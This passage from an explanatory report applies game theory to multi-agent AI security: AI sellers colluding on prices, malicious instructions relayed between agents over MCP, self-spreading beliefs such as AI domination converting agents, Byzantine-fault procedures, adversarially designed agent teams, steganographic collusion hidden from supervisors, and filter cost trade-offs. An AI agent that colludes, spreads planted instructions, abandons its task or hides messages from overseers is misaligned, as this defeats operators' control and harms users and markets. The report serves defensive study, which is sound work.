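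A market operator could therefore make collusion harder by admitting more sellers that run on different kinds of software. But one owner could control several sellers, so this defence also depends on knowing who owns each one. Sellers may also learn to collude better. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model revised the agents' general instructions after each simulation, and the agents developed stable collusion that carried over to other settings.

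Programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that the classical definitions of collusion-proof rules don't cover this kind of collusion. Prices may therefore stay high even if a designer proves that no group can gain by agreeing to lie.

AI sellers don't always collude. In another *Agent Bazaar* market, five firms sold identical goods for a simulated year. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut one another until 87 percent went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged more than three times their costs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran them, none went bankrupt and prices settled at about twice the cost. The rules were the same for both models, so an operator can't predict how a market will behave without knowing which models will trade in it.

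### What the rules leave out

Some losses remain even when everyone chooses their best strategy under the rules. Suppose the bike's buyer and seller each report a price limit, and the rule sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer honestly reports $100 and the seller $60, the price is $80. The buyer can lower it to $65 by reporting $70, and the seller has a similar reason to report a higher limit. If both misreport, they may miss a sale that would have benefited them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when neither side can be sure a sale would benefit both, no rules with voluntary participation can guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside money.

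Other losses arise because nobody can write down everything that matters. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Suppose a company pays an outside agent $1 for each customer message it answers within five minutes. A careful answer costs the agent 50 cents in computing and is worth $5 to the company. A careless answer costs 10 cents and is worth $2. If the contract can't define care in terms a judge could verify, an agent that responds only to the payment will be careless, and the two sides together will be $2.60 worse off per message than if it had been careful.

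The company could deduct money for complaints, but the agent might then avoid difficult customers. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that can't be measured, so a weaker reward is sometimes better. Reputation can partly make up for what such rewards miss, because customers can stop using a careless agent without proving anything to a judge.

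Contracts with AI agents are easier to check than many contracts with people, because an operator can save every message an agent reads and every action it takes. But someone still has to decide which of those actions were careful, and that review has to cost less than the $2.60 at stake.

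## Can a team of agents withstand a member that turns against it?

Contracts and deposits suit agents with different owners. A company that splits a job among its own agents usually doesn't use them, because its agents are supposed to be on the same side. One agent might read incoming documents, another search a database and a third make payments. Outsiders can most easily reach the agent that reads documents, but the one that makes payments can do the most damage. An attacker therefore wants the document-reading agent to pass an instruction to the payment agent.

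### A request from a colleague

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks and the others carry them out without independently checking them. An attacker who takes over even a minor agent can use it to send instructions to the rest.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models to install malicious software. Seventeen complied when the request came directly from the user, and 15 when it was hidden in a document. All 18 complied when another agent passed it on, including Llama 4, which had refused in both other tests.

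The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it failed even once in up to 18 runs, so the totals don't show how much more often models obeyed a colleague. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, which probably made it more obedient. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier. Still, the results suggest that an agent's refusal of a stranger's request is a poor guide to how it will treat the same request from a colleague.

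In 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated similar attacks on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the French government and others. Many of these systems used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* explains that the malicious text first reaches a minor agent, such as a document translator, which often has weak filters or none. That agent passes the text on as an ordinary task, and the next agent obeys it because it came from an internal sender. In some cases the attacker could make a server contact parts of the company's network that outsiders can't reach.

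Mohiuddin's preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), attributes the attacks to standards whose designers each assumed that theirs would operate alone. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* quotes another security researcher, Markus Vervier, who considers the attacks a form of prompt injection. This seems fair, but a filter that checks only text from outside the company would miss the second step. The flaw in Google's database tool scored 8 out of 10 for severity and one at the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7. Both companies have fixed them.

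Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) points out that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents can mistake repetition for confirmation. If one agent misreads a log and three others repeat its summary, the team seems to have four independent sources when it has only one. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that checked their owner's identity by messaging the suspect account made a similar mistake.

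### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can reach more of a team if each deceived agent tries to deceive others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that make agents pass them on. Six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread a belief through messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the belief.

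A harmless belief, such as devotion to whales, spread among agents using most of the models. The belief that AI should dominate people also spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some converted Gemini agents dropped their coding work and wrote programs to spread the message. Seriously harmful actions were rarer, and agents probed the network in only one of 20 trials.

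In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. If each meeting converts the other agent with probability *p* and each converted agent meets *k* others, it converts *pk* of them on average. The idea spreads when

*pk* > 1.

If *p*, the chance that a meeting passes the idea on, is 20 percent and each convert has ten meetings, the number of new converts doubles at every step. If a defence cuts *p* to 2 percent, each convert produces only 0.2 more on average, and the idea soon dies out. A defence can therefore stop an outbreak without protecting every agent.

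According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), 88 percent of attempts to pass an instruction to another agent used the file that holds an agent's standing instructions, and 55 percent of those attempts succeeded. The other 12 percent used ordinary files, and about 17 percent of those succeeded. Stopping agents from editing their standing instructions would probably block much of the spread.

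A one-paragraph warning about such ideas in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of it. The researchers then spent 15 rounds adapting their messages to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried more than 150 versions, and none converted more than one agent in a chain. This is better evidence than a test with fixed messages, but it covers only one model. The warning may also be less effective against instructions that look like routine work, as Mohiuddin's did.

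More capable models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as Haiku 4.5 in the chain experiment, while Sonnet 4.6 found the planted text in its own instructions, deleted it and warned its partner.

### Seven members and two traitors

Computer scientists have long studied teams in which some members may lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a city who must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. A traitor can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". Engineers now call a failure a Byzantine fault when the faulty member of a system may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different members.

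Suppose seven agents each run one of a company's warehouses, and they must all switch to a new stock system or all keep the old one. One of them, the leader, sends the order. The honest members should all do the same thing, and if the leader is honest, they should do what it ordered.

If one member of a team of three is a traitor, the team can't guarantee that its honest members will act together and obey an honest leader. Suppose member A receives "switch" from the leader, while B reports receiving "stay". Either B is lying or the leader sent two different orders, and A can't tell which. Because the leader might be honest, A has to switch. By the same reasoning, B has to stay if told to stay. A dishonest leader can therefore split the two honest members by sending them different orders.

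Six members can't withstand two traitors either. If they could, three members could withstand one traitor by each playing the parts of two, which is impossible. In general, a team that uses unsigned messages and has *f* traitors needs at least

3*f* + 1

members. For two traitors, that makes seven. The procedure for seven members has four steps:

1. The leader sends its order to the other six.
2. Each of the six tells the other five what it received.
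3. Each member passes on every report to the four members who haven't yet handled it.
4. For each of the six, every honest member decides by majority what that agent received. It then follows the majority of the six results, or stays with the old system if there is a tie.

If the leader is honest and orders a switch, four of the other six members are also honest, so "switch" wins by at least four to two. If the leader is a traitor, only one of the other six is a traitor. That traitor may report different things to different members, but in the third step the five honest members compare its reports and settle on the same version. They then count the same six results and reach the same decision.

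The procedure takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages for a single order. If all seven members share their views this way, they send 1,092 messages.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit on how many traitors a team can withstand. If a leader signs two different orders, the honest members will discover it as soon as they compare them. Agents can easily sign messages with ordinary software, but a signature proves only who sent a message. If an attacker has deceived the sender, the attacker's instructions will still carry a valid signature.

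The bound also assumes that the company knows how many members could turn traitor. An attacker can exceed any limit by adding members under false names (a Sybil attack) or by sending a message that converts honest members.

### When language models try to agree

The proof shows that a procedure exists, but agents left to discuss a question may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with. Without any traitors, they succeeded in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 percent.

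Adding traitors made agreement rarer, mostly because the discussion ran out of time. The traitors seldom got the group to accept an invalid result. A stalled discussion is a fairly safe failure for a team that approves payments, but it could be disastrous for one that has to shut down a machine. Warning the larger model that there might be traitors cut its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent when there were none.

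Ordinary software can help a team withstand traitors. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave 15 honest agents a similar task and added traitors who pushed for very high or very low numbers. With two traitors, well within the bound, the honest agents agreed in one of ten trials. They agreed in all ten after the researchers added a filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them.

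In a team of seven with two traitors, the filter removes the two highest and two lowest numbers. If the honest members propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26 and the traitors propose 0 and 50, the filter leaves 22, 23 and 25. Two traitors can't get a number outside the honest members' range past the filter, because at least one of the three lowest numbers and at least one of the three highest must come from honest members.

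The filter worked even when the number of traitors exceeded the bound, but those traitors had no information about the filter. A traitor with that information could propose numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals. Anand and Pappas also used a very small model. Software can't sort plans or code from lowest to highest.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents stayed reliable on school mathematics problems with up to six malicious members out of seven, which seems to contradict the bound. This is probably because an honest agent can check a calculation itself, whereas a warehouse agent can't work out what the leader told another agent. A team should therefore do better on questions whose answers its members can check. The traitors in the experiment may also have been easier to resist than the worst possible ones, which the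 bound covers.

### Seven copies of one model

Suppose a false invoice has a 5 percent chance of deceiving any one agent. If the seven agents fail independently, the chance that it deceives three or more, exceeding the limit of two traitors, is about 0.4 percent. If they are copies that all react alike, the chance is 5 percent, the same as for a single agent.

A team is easier to attack when all its agents run the same model. An attacker can test messages on a private copy until one works, and that message may then turn the whole team. ZDNET's *As AI agents spread, so do the risks, scholars say* describes a 2024 simulation in which one altered image spread through a group of agents that all used the model LLaVA. Each agent stored the image and later showed it to others, and it worked on them because they ran the same model.

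Real copies don't react identically, because they have different jobs, see different material and choose their words partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents made the same mistakes on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. If *ρ* is the correlation, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that *n* agents are worth:

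*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten copies are worth about 1.4 and ten different models about 2.2. For a team of seven, the formula gives 1.4 and 2.1.

Using different models helps, but the benefit is limited. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that developers often use similar designs, training data and training methods. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87 percent chose the same wrong answer.

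These were ordinary mistakes. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks don't always carry over between models, but every attack in Gray Swan's benchmark had worked on several. A determined attacker can therefore probably find some that deceive most of a mixed team.

Lamport and colleagues noted in 1982 that if a faulty radar gives a meaningless reading, their procedure ensures only that every computer uses the same reading. They therefore recommended several radars as well as several computers. Likewise, seven agents that read the same false invoice may all agree to pay it. It would be safer to have one agent read the invoice, another check the supplier's account number in old payment records and a third look for the original order.

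### Designing a team with a traitor in mind

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, let a language model design the team. They treated the design as a Stackelberg game, with the designer moving first. If *a* is the team and *a′* the same team after the most harmful change the adversary can make, the designer looks for

max E[ *q*(*a*) + *s*(*a′*) ],

where *q* measures the quality of the team's ordinary work and *s* its safety under attack.

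The designer, GPT-5.1, chooses the agents, their instructions and tools, and who can talk to whom. The adversary, Qwen3 32B, picks one agent and rewrites its instructions to do as much harm as possible. It makes 25 attempts, learning from earlier ones, and reports the five most harmful. The designer then revises the team, and the cycle repeats 25 times. All the team's agents use Llama 3.3.

The starting teams already had limited permissions and filters on their tools. The table shows safety scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, for four of the six tasks. A language model gave the scores, which agreed well with human ratings of 50 runs. Scores under attack are averages over the five most harmful attempts.

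| Task | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, attacked | MaMa's team, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

One rewritten agent was enough to make the starting teams send large sums of money or delete a user's files. MaMa's teams were much safer, and their ordinary work was about as good as that of teams designed for quality alone. They often required one agent to request a risky action, another to prepare it and a third to approve it. Agents also watched one another and tried to repair any damage, for instance by apologising for spam the rewritten agent had sent, though an apology can't recover a payment.

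### Attacks the designer hadn't seen

The designer had prepared for the kind of attack used to produce these scores, so Nöther and colleagues also tried others. They had an adversary running a different model, Gemma 3, search for new attacks on the finished teams. Safety scores stayed about the same or rose slightly for three tasks, but fell from 4.63 to 4.00 for writing code.

Two other tests measured attack success rates. In one, the adversary had to make a particular agent carry out a harmful action that the researchers had chosen. In the other, it planted instructions in the results of the team's tools, without rewriting any agents. The table compares MaMa with the starting teams' permission limits and filters, and with guardian agents, which watch messages and actions and stop the work when they detect harm.

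| Task and attack | Limits and filters | Guardian agents | MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, chosen action | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant, chosen action | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| Financial articles, chosen action | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Writing code, chosen action | 47% | 45% | 25% |
| Travel planning, planted text | 21% | 10% | 1% |
| Personal assistant, planted text | 46% | 30% | 24% |
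| Financial articles, planted text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing code, planted text | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The improvement carries over to other attacks, though unevenly. When the team wrote code, MaMa gave no real advantage against planted text, and marking outside text as data did slightly better, at 8 percent. The zeros for financial articles mean little because that team used its tools only at the end, when planted text could no longer affect the work.

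Most of the teams also stayed fairly safe when the adversary rewrote up to three agents, although the designer had planned for only one. Preparing for three from the start made the personal assistant slightly safer but lowered its quality score from 3.4 to 1.5, and it made the teams that wrote articles and code less safe.

A stronger attacker might do considerably better. The adversary had only 25 attempts, while Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search could make up to 800. It also couldn't change the team's tools or communication links. More importantly, the main search assumed that only the rewritten agent would turn against the team. The other agents all used the same model, so a message that deceives the agent preparing a payment may also deceive the one approving it. The test with planted text comes closest to measuring this risk, but Nöther and colleagues don't describe adapting the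 text to the finished teams.

### Members that work together

A rule that three agents must approve a payment assumes that they won't conspire. Schroeder de Witt includes secret collusion in a research agenda on threats between agents, which tests of single agents would miss. Agents could hide messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography), so that a supervisor who read everything would see nothing wrong. They could also divide an attack into steps that each look harmless. For example, one agent might ask for a list of customers, another for their payment dates and a third for an email template, which together would be enough for a convincing fraud.

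In the clearest collusion in *Mind Viruses*, converted agents openly discussed isolating colleagues who hadn't adopted the belief. Agents that had started without the belief sometimes began these discussions. A supervisor who read the messages could have stepped in, but this doesn't show how well supervisors would detect agents that were trying to hide their collusion.

Schroeder de Witt proposes adapting methods from cryptography, such as secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. But some related tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs, don't yet work at the scale of the largest models. Researchers also don't know how much performance agents would lose by communicating more securely in ordinary language.

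The agenda's discussion of how attacks spread draws on research into epidemics and financial crises, where the pattern of connections matters a great deal. In the coding experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach the team only through one other member.

But cutting links can make it harder for honest members to agree. Anand and Pappas cite a proof that a team using unsigned messages needs more than 2*f* separate routes between any two members, as well as 3*f* + 1 members. With two traitors, it needs at least five routes, so a team of seven can drop very few links. With signed messages, the honest members only need to stay connected to one another. The company could then remove more links to slow the spread of an attack, and the honest members could still agree on an order.

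## When does suspicion cost more than it saves?

Removing links between agents slows an attack but also delays honest messages. Most defences hinder legitimate use in a similar way. CaMeL's policy checks, for instance, cut the number of banking tasks an agent completed by nearly half. Because most messages and trading partners are honest, a small loss in each honest case can add up to more than the damage the attacks would have done.

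### Ten attacks in 10,000 messages

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 messages, 10 of them malicious. A filter catches 99 percent of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. On average it flags 9.9 malicious messages and 99.9 honest ones, so only about 9 percent of the flagged messages are malicious.

Many people would expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusions in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people still don't understand how low a false alarm rate has to be. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the filter could flag only one honest message in 1,000.

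On a busy network, a 1 percent false alarm rate means thousands of false alarms a day, according to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026). *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) presents a detector for malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than expected. The paper still favors false alarms over missed attacks, as long as analysts can review them. That seems reasonable for a company with analysts, but a user who finds that ten alarms in eleven are false may soon stop reading them.

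### When a 9 percent chance is enough

A filter can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Write *p* for the chance that a message is malicious, *L* for the loss from a successful attack and *c* for the cost of blocking an honest message. Blocking pays when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If an attack costs the operator $1,000 and a blocked honest message costs $1, the operator should block any message with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being malicious. A flagged message has a 9 percent chance, so the operator should block it. If an attack costs only $5, the threshold rises to about 17 percent, and the operator should deliver flagged messages.

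| Policy | Honest messages blocked | Successful attacks | Total cost if an attack costs $1,000 | Total cost if an attack costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 0 | 10 | $10,000 | $50 |
| Block flagged messages | 99.9 | 0.1 | $200 | $100 |
| Block everything | 9,990 | 0 | $9,990 | $9,990 |

The same filter saves $9,800 in one case and wastes $50 in the other. An agent's level of suspicion should therefore depend on both the message and how much the next action could lose.

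For example, the bill-paying assistant can summarise a flagged email without asking the user, because a summary does little harm. But if asking costs $2 of the user's time and always exposes a false bill, the assistant should ask before paying any flagged bill over about $20. For unflagged bills, the limit would be about $198,000, because only one unflagged message in 99,000 is malicious.

That second limit is much too high if attackers adapt. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters about nine times in ten. If the filter catches only one attack in ten, the limit for unflagged bills falls to about $2,200. Thieves can also split a theft into bills just below the limit, so the assistant should count the total it has paid to each new account.

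### What safe play gives up

An operator can avoid estimating *p* by always preparing for the worst opponent. But equilibrium play does worse against a weak opponent than a best response would, as in rock-paper-scissors.

*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) measured the difference in two-player Texas hold'em. The program played an approximate equilibrium for 1,000 hands while recording how often the opponent folded, called and raised. It then estimated the opponent's strategy from these records, played a best response to the estimate, and updated both every 50 hands. The table shows average winnings per hand if the small bet, the game's basic unit, is $1.

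| Opponent | Approximate equilibrium | Exploiting program |
|---|---|---|
| Always raises | $0.79 | $1.39 |
| Plays at random | $0.85 | $1.77 |
| Dr. Sahbak, a competition program | $0.67 | $1.16 |
| Tommybot, a competition program | $0.55 | $1.05 |

The exploiting program could also mispredict its opponent. Soon after it began exploiting the player who always raised, it bluffed with a very weak hand. It had little data on how this opponent responded to raises so late in a hand, and predicted that the opponent would fold weak cards as an equilibrium player would. The opponent raised again, and the program lost heavily. A cleverer opponent could cause such errors on purpose by playing badly for a while and then exploiting the program's response.

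Risking only past winnings can be unsafe, because a player who is $50 ahead may have been lucky against an opponent who made no mistakes. For this reason, Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded in 2011 that nobody could exploit an opponent and still guarantee the equilibrium result.

They later overturned this conclusion in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) by counting the opponent's mistakes instead of the winnings. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that a mistake counts as a gift if it does worse against an equilibrium strategy than the opponent's best response would. The player keeps a running total of gifts and never uses a strategy whose exploitability exceeds it. One version of the method is called "risk what you've won in expectation".

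In the inbox game, both channels cost the operator about $133 a day under its two-in-three mixture. An attacker who uses web pages nine days in ten therefore gives no gifts, and the operator can't safely exploit this habit.

Each day without an attack gives the operator a gift of $133. After two such days, the operator has $267 in gifts and can risk checking only web pages for one day. If the attacker switches to email that day, the operator loses $400, no more than it would lose over three ordinary days at $133 each. But the operator has to be sure that no attack happened on the first two days, since a missed attack would look the same. The methods that Jeary and Turrini tested likewise assume that players see each other's cards at the end of a hand.

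Jeary and Turrini adapted the method for players who have only an approximate equilibrium, and tested it on a small poker game with six cards. Against a random opponent, it raised average winnings from 14p to 27p per hand. Against an opponent that played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for 900, a player using the method lost 3.5p per hand, slightly less than the 4.1p lost with the fixed strategy.

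A player who accepts a small possible loss can start exploiting an opponent sooner. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) let the user set a limit on the average loss per hand. Their program proposes a strategy based on what it has learned about the opponent, calculates how much that strategy would lose to the worst possible opponent, and plays it only if the loss is within the limit. A wrong estimate of the opponent can therefore reduce winnings, but it can't push the expected loss past the limit.

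Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a half-cautious strategy achieved 46 percent of the possible gain with 6 percent of the exploitability of a full best response. Guaranteeing a limit on exploitability requires calculating the worst case exactly, which is possible in the small games tested but not in Go or an email inbox.

Some games don't offer such a favorable tradeoff. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins $1 if the choices match and loses $1 if they don't. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) considers a player who has a prediction of the opponent's choice. If the player trusts it with weight *λ* and otherwise plays the equilibrium, they can fall short of the best result by at most 1 − *λ* dollars when the prediction is right and 1 + *λ* dollars when it is wrong. These two limits always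 add up to $2, so trusting the prediction more lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount.

These results all apply to zero-sum games. For other games, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes that a player assume the other side will, with a small probability, try to harm the player as much as possible, and will otherwise pursue its own interests.

### Two honest traders and no sale

Suppose the bike's buyer and seller live in different cities and have agreed on $80. The buyer values the bike at $100 and the seller at $60, so each would gain $20. If the buyer pays first and the seller is a fraud, the buyer loses $80, so paying first is worthwhile only if the seller is more than 80 percent likely to be honest. If the seller ships first, they risk losing a bike they value at $60, so they need to be more than 75 percent sure the buyer is honest.

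If the buyer and seller of a bike each think the other is 70 percent likely to be honest, neither will send the money or the bike first. Even if both are honest, they lose a sale worth $40 to them combined. A company that held the money until the bike arrived could save the sale for a $5 fee. An agent that was merely more suspicious would make matters worse.

Distrust also destroys sales when nobody fears fraud, because each side suspects the other of hiding its real price limit. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Chatterjee and Samuelson showed in 1983 that strategic bids leave some worthwhile trades undone. In a standard example, each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the price is halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with limit *v* and a seller with limit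 *s* name the prices

(2/3)*v* + 8⅓ and (2/3)*s* + 25.

A buyer who would pay $70 bids $55, and a seller who would accept $60 asks for $65, so they miss a sale that would have gained them $10 in total. Trade happens only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. This loses 44 percent of worthwhile sales but only 16 percent of the possible gain, because the lost sales are the least valuable.

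Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no rules can remove this loss entirely without outside money. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rules always preserve at least half of the potential gain, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Their result caps the loss from hidden price limits, but not the loss from fear of fraud, which can stop every sale.

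The loss shrinks when there are more traders. Preston McAfee's 1992 method identifies the worthwhile sales and, if necessary, drops the least valuable one and uses its bids to set prices for the rest. Suppose three buyers value an item at $100, $90 and $70, and three sellers would accept $40, $55 and $60. The method drops the last pair, charges the other two buyers $70 each and pays the other two sellers $60 each. Nobody gains by lying, but the dropped pair lose a sale that would have gained them $10 between them.

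### An adviser that can't tell who is asking

AI companies have a similar problem with their users. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they claimed that they expected a coworker to do this to them and asked what to watch for, it listed the tactics. The October paper examines whether a clever enough adviser could find an answer that helped only the honest user.

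In the paper's main model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game. Both know all the payoffs, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. The adviser has no such limit, but it doesn't know who is asking, so anything it tells the defender also reaches the attacker.

The proof uses the fact that one side's best strategy gives away the other's. In the inbox game, suppose the attacker learns that the operator's best plan mixes checks of email and web pages. The attacker then needs to use email with a probability *q* that makes the two checks equally costly to the operator:

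200(1 − *q*) = 400*q*,

so *q* is 1/3. With two channels anyone can work this out, but in a large game, finding either side's strategy from scratch is as hard as any problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning without an explosion in running time as the problem grows. Once the attacker has the defender's strategy, all that remains is a system of linear equations, which many processors can solve together very quickly.

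The theorem covers almost all two-player zero-sum games, leaving out those with certain exact ties. It assumes that the attacker can solve such equations, as well as any problem the defender can. Three things then can't all be true:

- The adviser gives the defender enough information to find their best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't get enough information to find theirs.
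- The adviser gives both players the same advice.

Any two are possible together if the attacker can't solve every game alone. Mattsson and colleagues prove a similar result for a defender who divides guards of different strengths between two targets. From the defender's best plan, the attacker can learn whether the guards can be split into two equally strong groups, and so how often to attack each target.

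In this theorem, the only people at risk are those who never asked for advice or didn't follow it. A defender who follows the advice gets at least the equilibrium result, whatever the attacker knows, just as the inbox operator loses nothing by announcing its plan. The theorem also doesn't apply if the attacker is less capable than the defender, as may be true of a petty thief facing a bank's security team.

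In a second model, the players lack information instead of computing power. Treasure is in one of two places, and the players share it if both look in the right one. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the adviser tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender gets three quarters on average, but if the adviser tells both players, each gets half.

Choosing which facts to publish can help the defender. Another game has four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation helps only the defender, and in the other two it helps only the attacker. Publishing everything gives the defender an average payoff of 1/2, the same as publishing nothing. An adviser that publishes the situation only in the first two cases raises the average to 3/4. A company follows much the same policy when it warns customers about a flaw they can fix today but stays quiet about one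 they can't.

Advice can even hurt the defender when the game isn't zero-sum. In one of the paper's examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An adviser that can prove a defender's strength will do so whenever the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away and the defender's payoff rises to 3. But the attacker can now infer from the adviser's silence that a defender is weak, and launches a major attack that reduces the defender's payoff to −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. A public list of companies that had passed a security test could have this effect. The adviser could avoid the loss by committing in advance to say nothing about any defender.

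### If the adviser can ask questions

The impossibility disappears if the adviser can reliably identify the defender and advise them privately. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it, or asking questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker. Some developers already release their newest models to approved users first.

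An adviser can help people without being certain that they are defenders. Suppose an answer is worth $10 to a defender but lets an attacker do $1,000 of damage. As with blocked messages, the adviser should answer if the chance that the person is an attacker is below about 1 percent. If 50 of every 1,000 people who ask are attackers and it can't tell them apart, it should refuse everyone. But suppose it first asks a follow-up question that 90 percent of defenders and 10 percent of attackers answer convincingly. Only 5 of the 860 people who pass are attackers, or about 0.6 percent, so it should help those who pass.

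If attackers learn to imitate victims and half of them pass, the share rises to 2.8 percent and the adviser should refuse again. Mattsson and colleagues make the same point about long conversations, in which an attacker may behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later. Whether the adviser should refuse depends on how much it can verify and how much effort a convincing imitation takes.

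Developers could also give everyone less precise advice, though competition discourages this because honest users would notice. Anthropic does something similar when it redirects suspected hacking requests to Opus 4.8. That model is less resistant to prompt injection, so redirecting users under suspicion can make the service more vulnerable to attacks by third parties.

### Costs that nobody knows

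These calculations are hard to apply because nobody knows the payoffs. An operator can't predict whether a successful attack will cost $1,000 or $50,000, or what a customer will do after the filter blocks an honest complaint. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) adds that the cost of an intrusion detector includes running it and the damage from attacks it misses, and that comparing detectors may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are.

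Often, though, the operator only has to choose between defences, and rough figures may be enough. The table compares three filters on the same 10,000 messages.

| Filter | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Honest messages blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1% | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 90% | 0.1% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 85% | 0.5% | 50.0 | 1.5 |

Filter C is worse than B whatever the costs are. Compared with B, filter A blocks about 90 more honest messages and stops 0.9 more attacks, so it is better if an attack costs more than about 100 times as much as a blocked honest message. An operator who estimates that an attack costs $1,000 to $50,000 and a blocked honest message costs 50 cents to $5 can choose A without narrowing either estimate, because the ratio is at least 200.

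The answer also depends on how common attacks are. If only one message in 10,000 is malicious, A is better only when an attack does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a blocked message, and the operator can no longer tell from its estimates whether that is true. The impossibility theorem avoids this difficulty because it applies to a whole class of games rather than one set of payoffs, although it assumes that the players know the payoffs.

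Rough payoff estimates are much less useful for deciding how often to inspect, because a rate that deters every attacker at one estimate of their gain may deter none if the gain is twice as large. An operator can compare how each inspection rate would perform across the plausible range of gains, and may reasonably choose one that is slightly higher than necessary in most cases but keeps deterrence from collapsing in any of them.

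A ranking also covers only the attacks in the model, so this one is no help against an attacker who doesn't use email.
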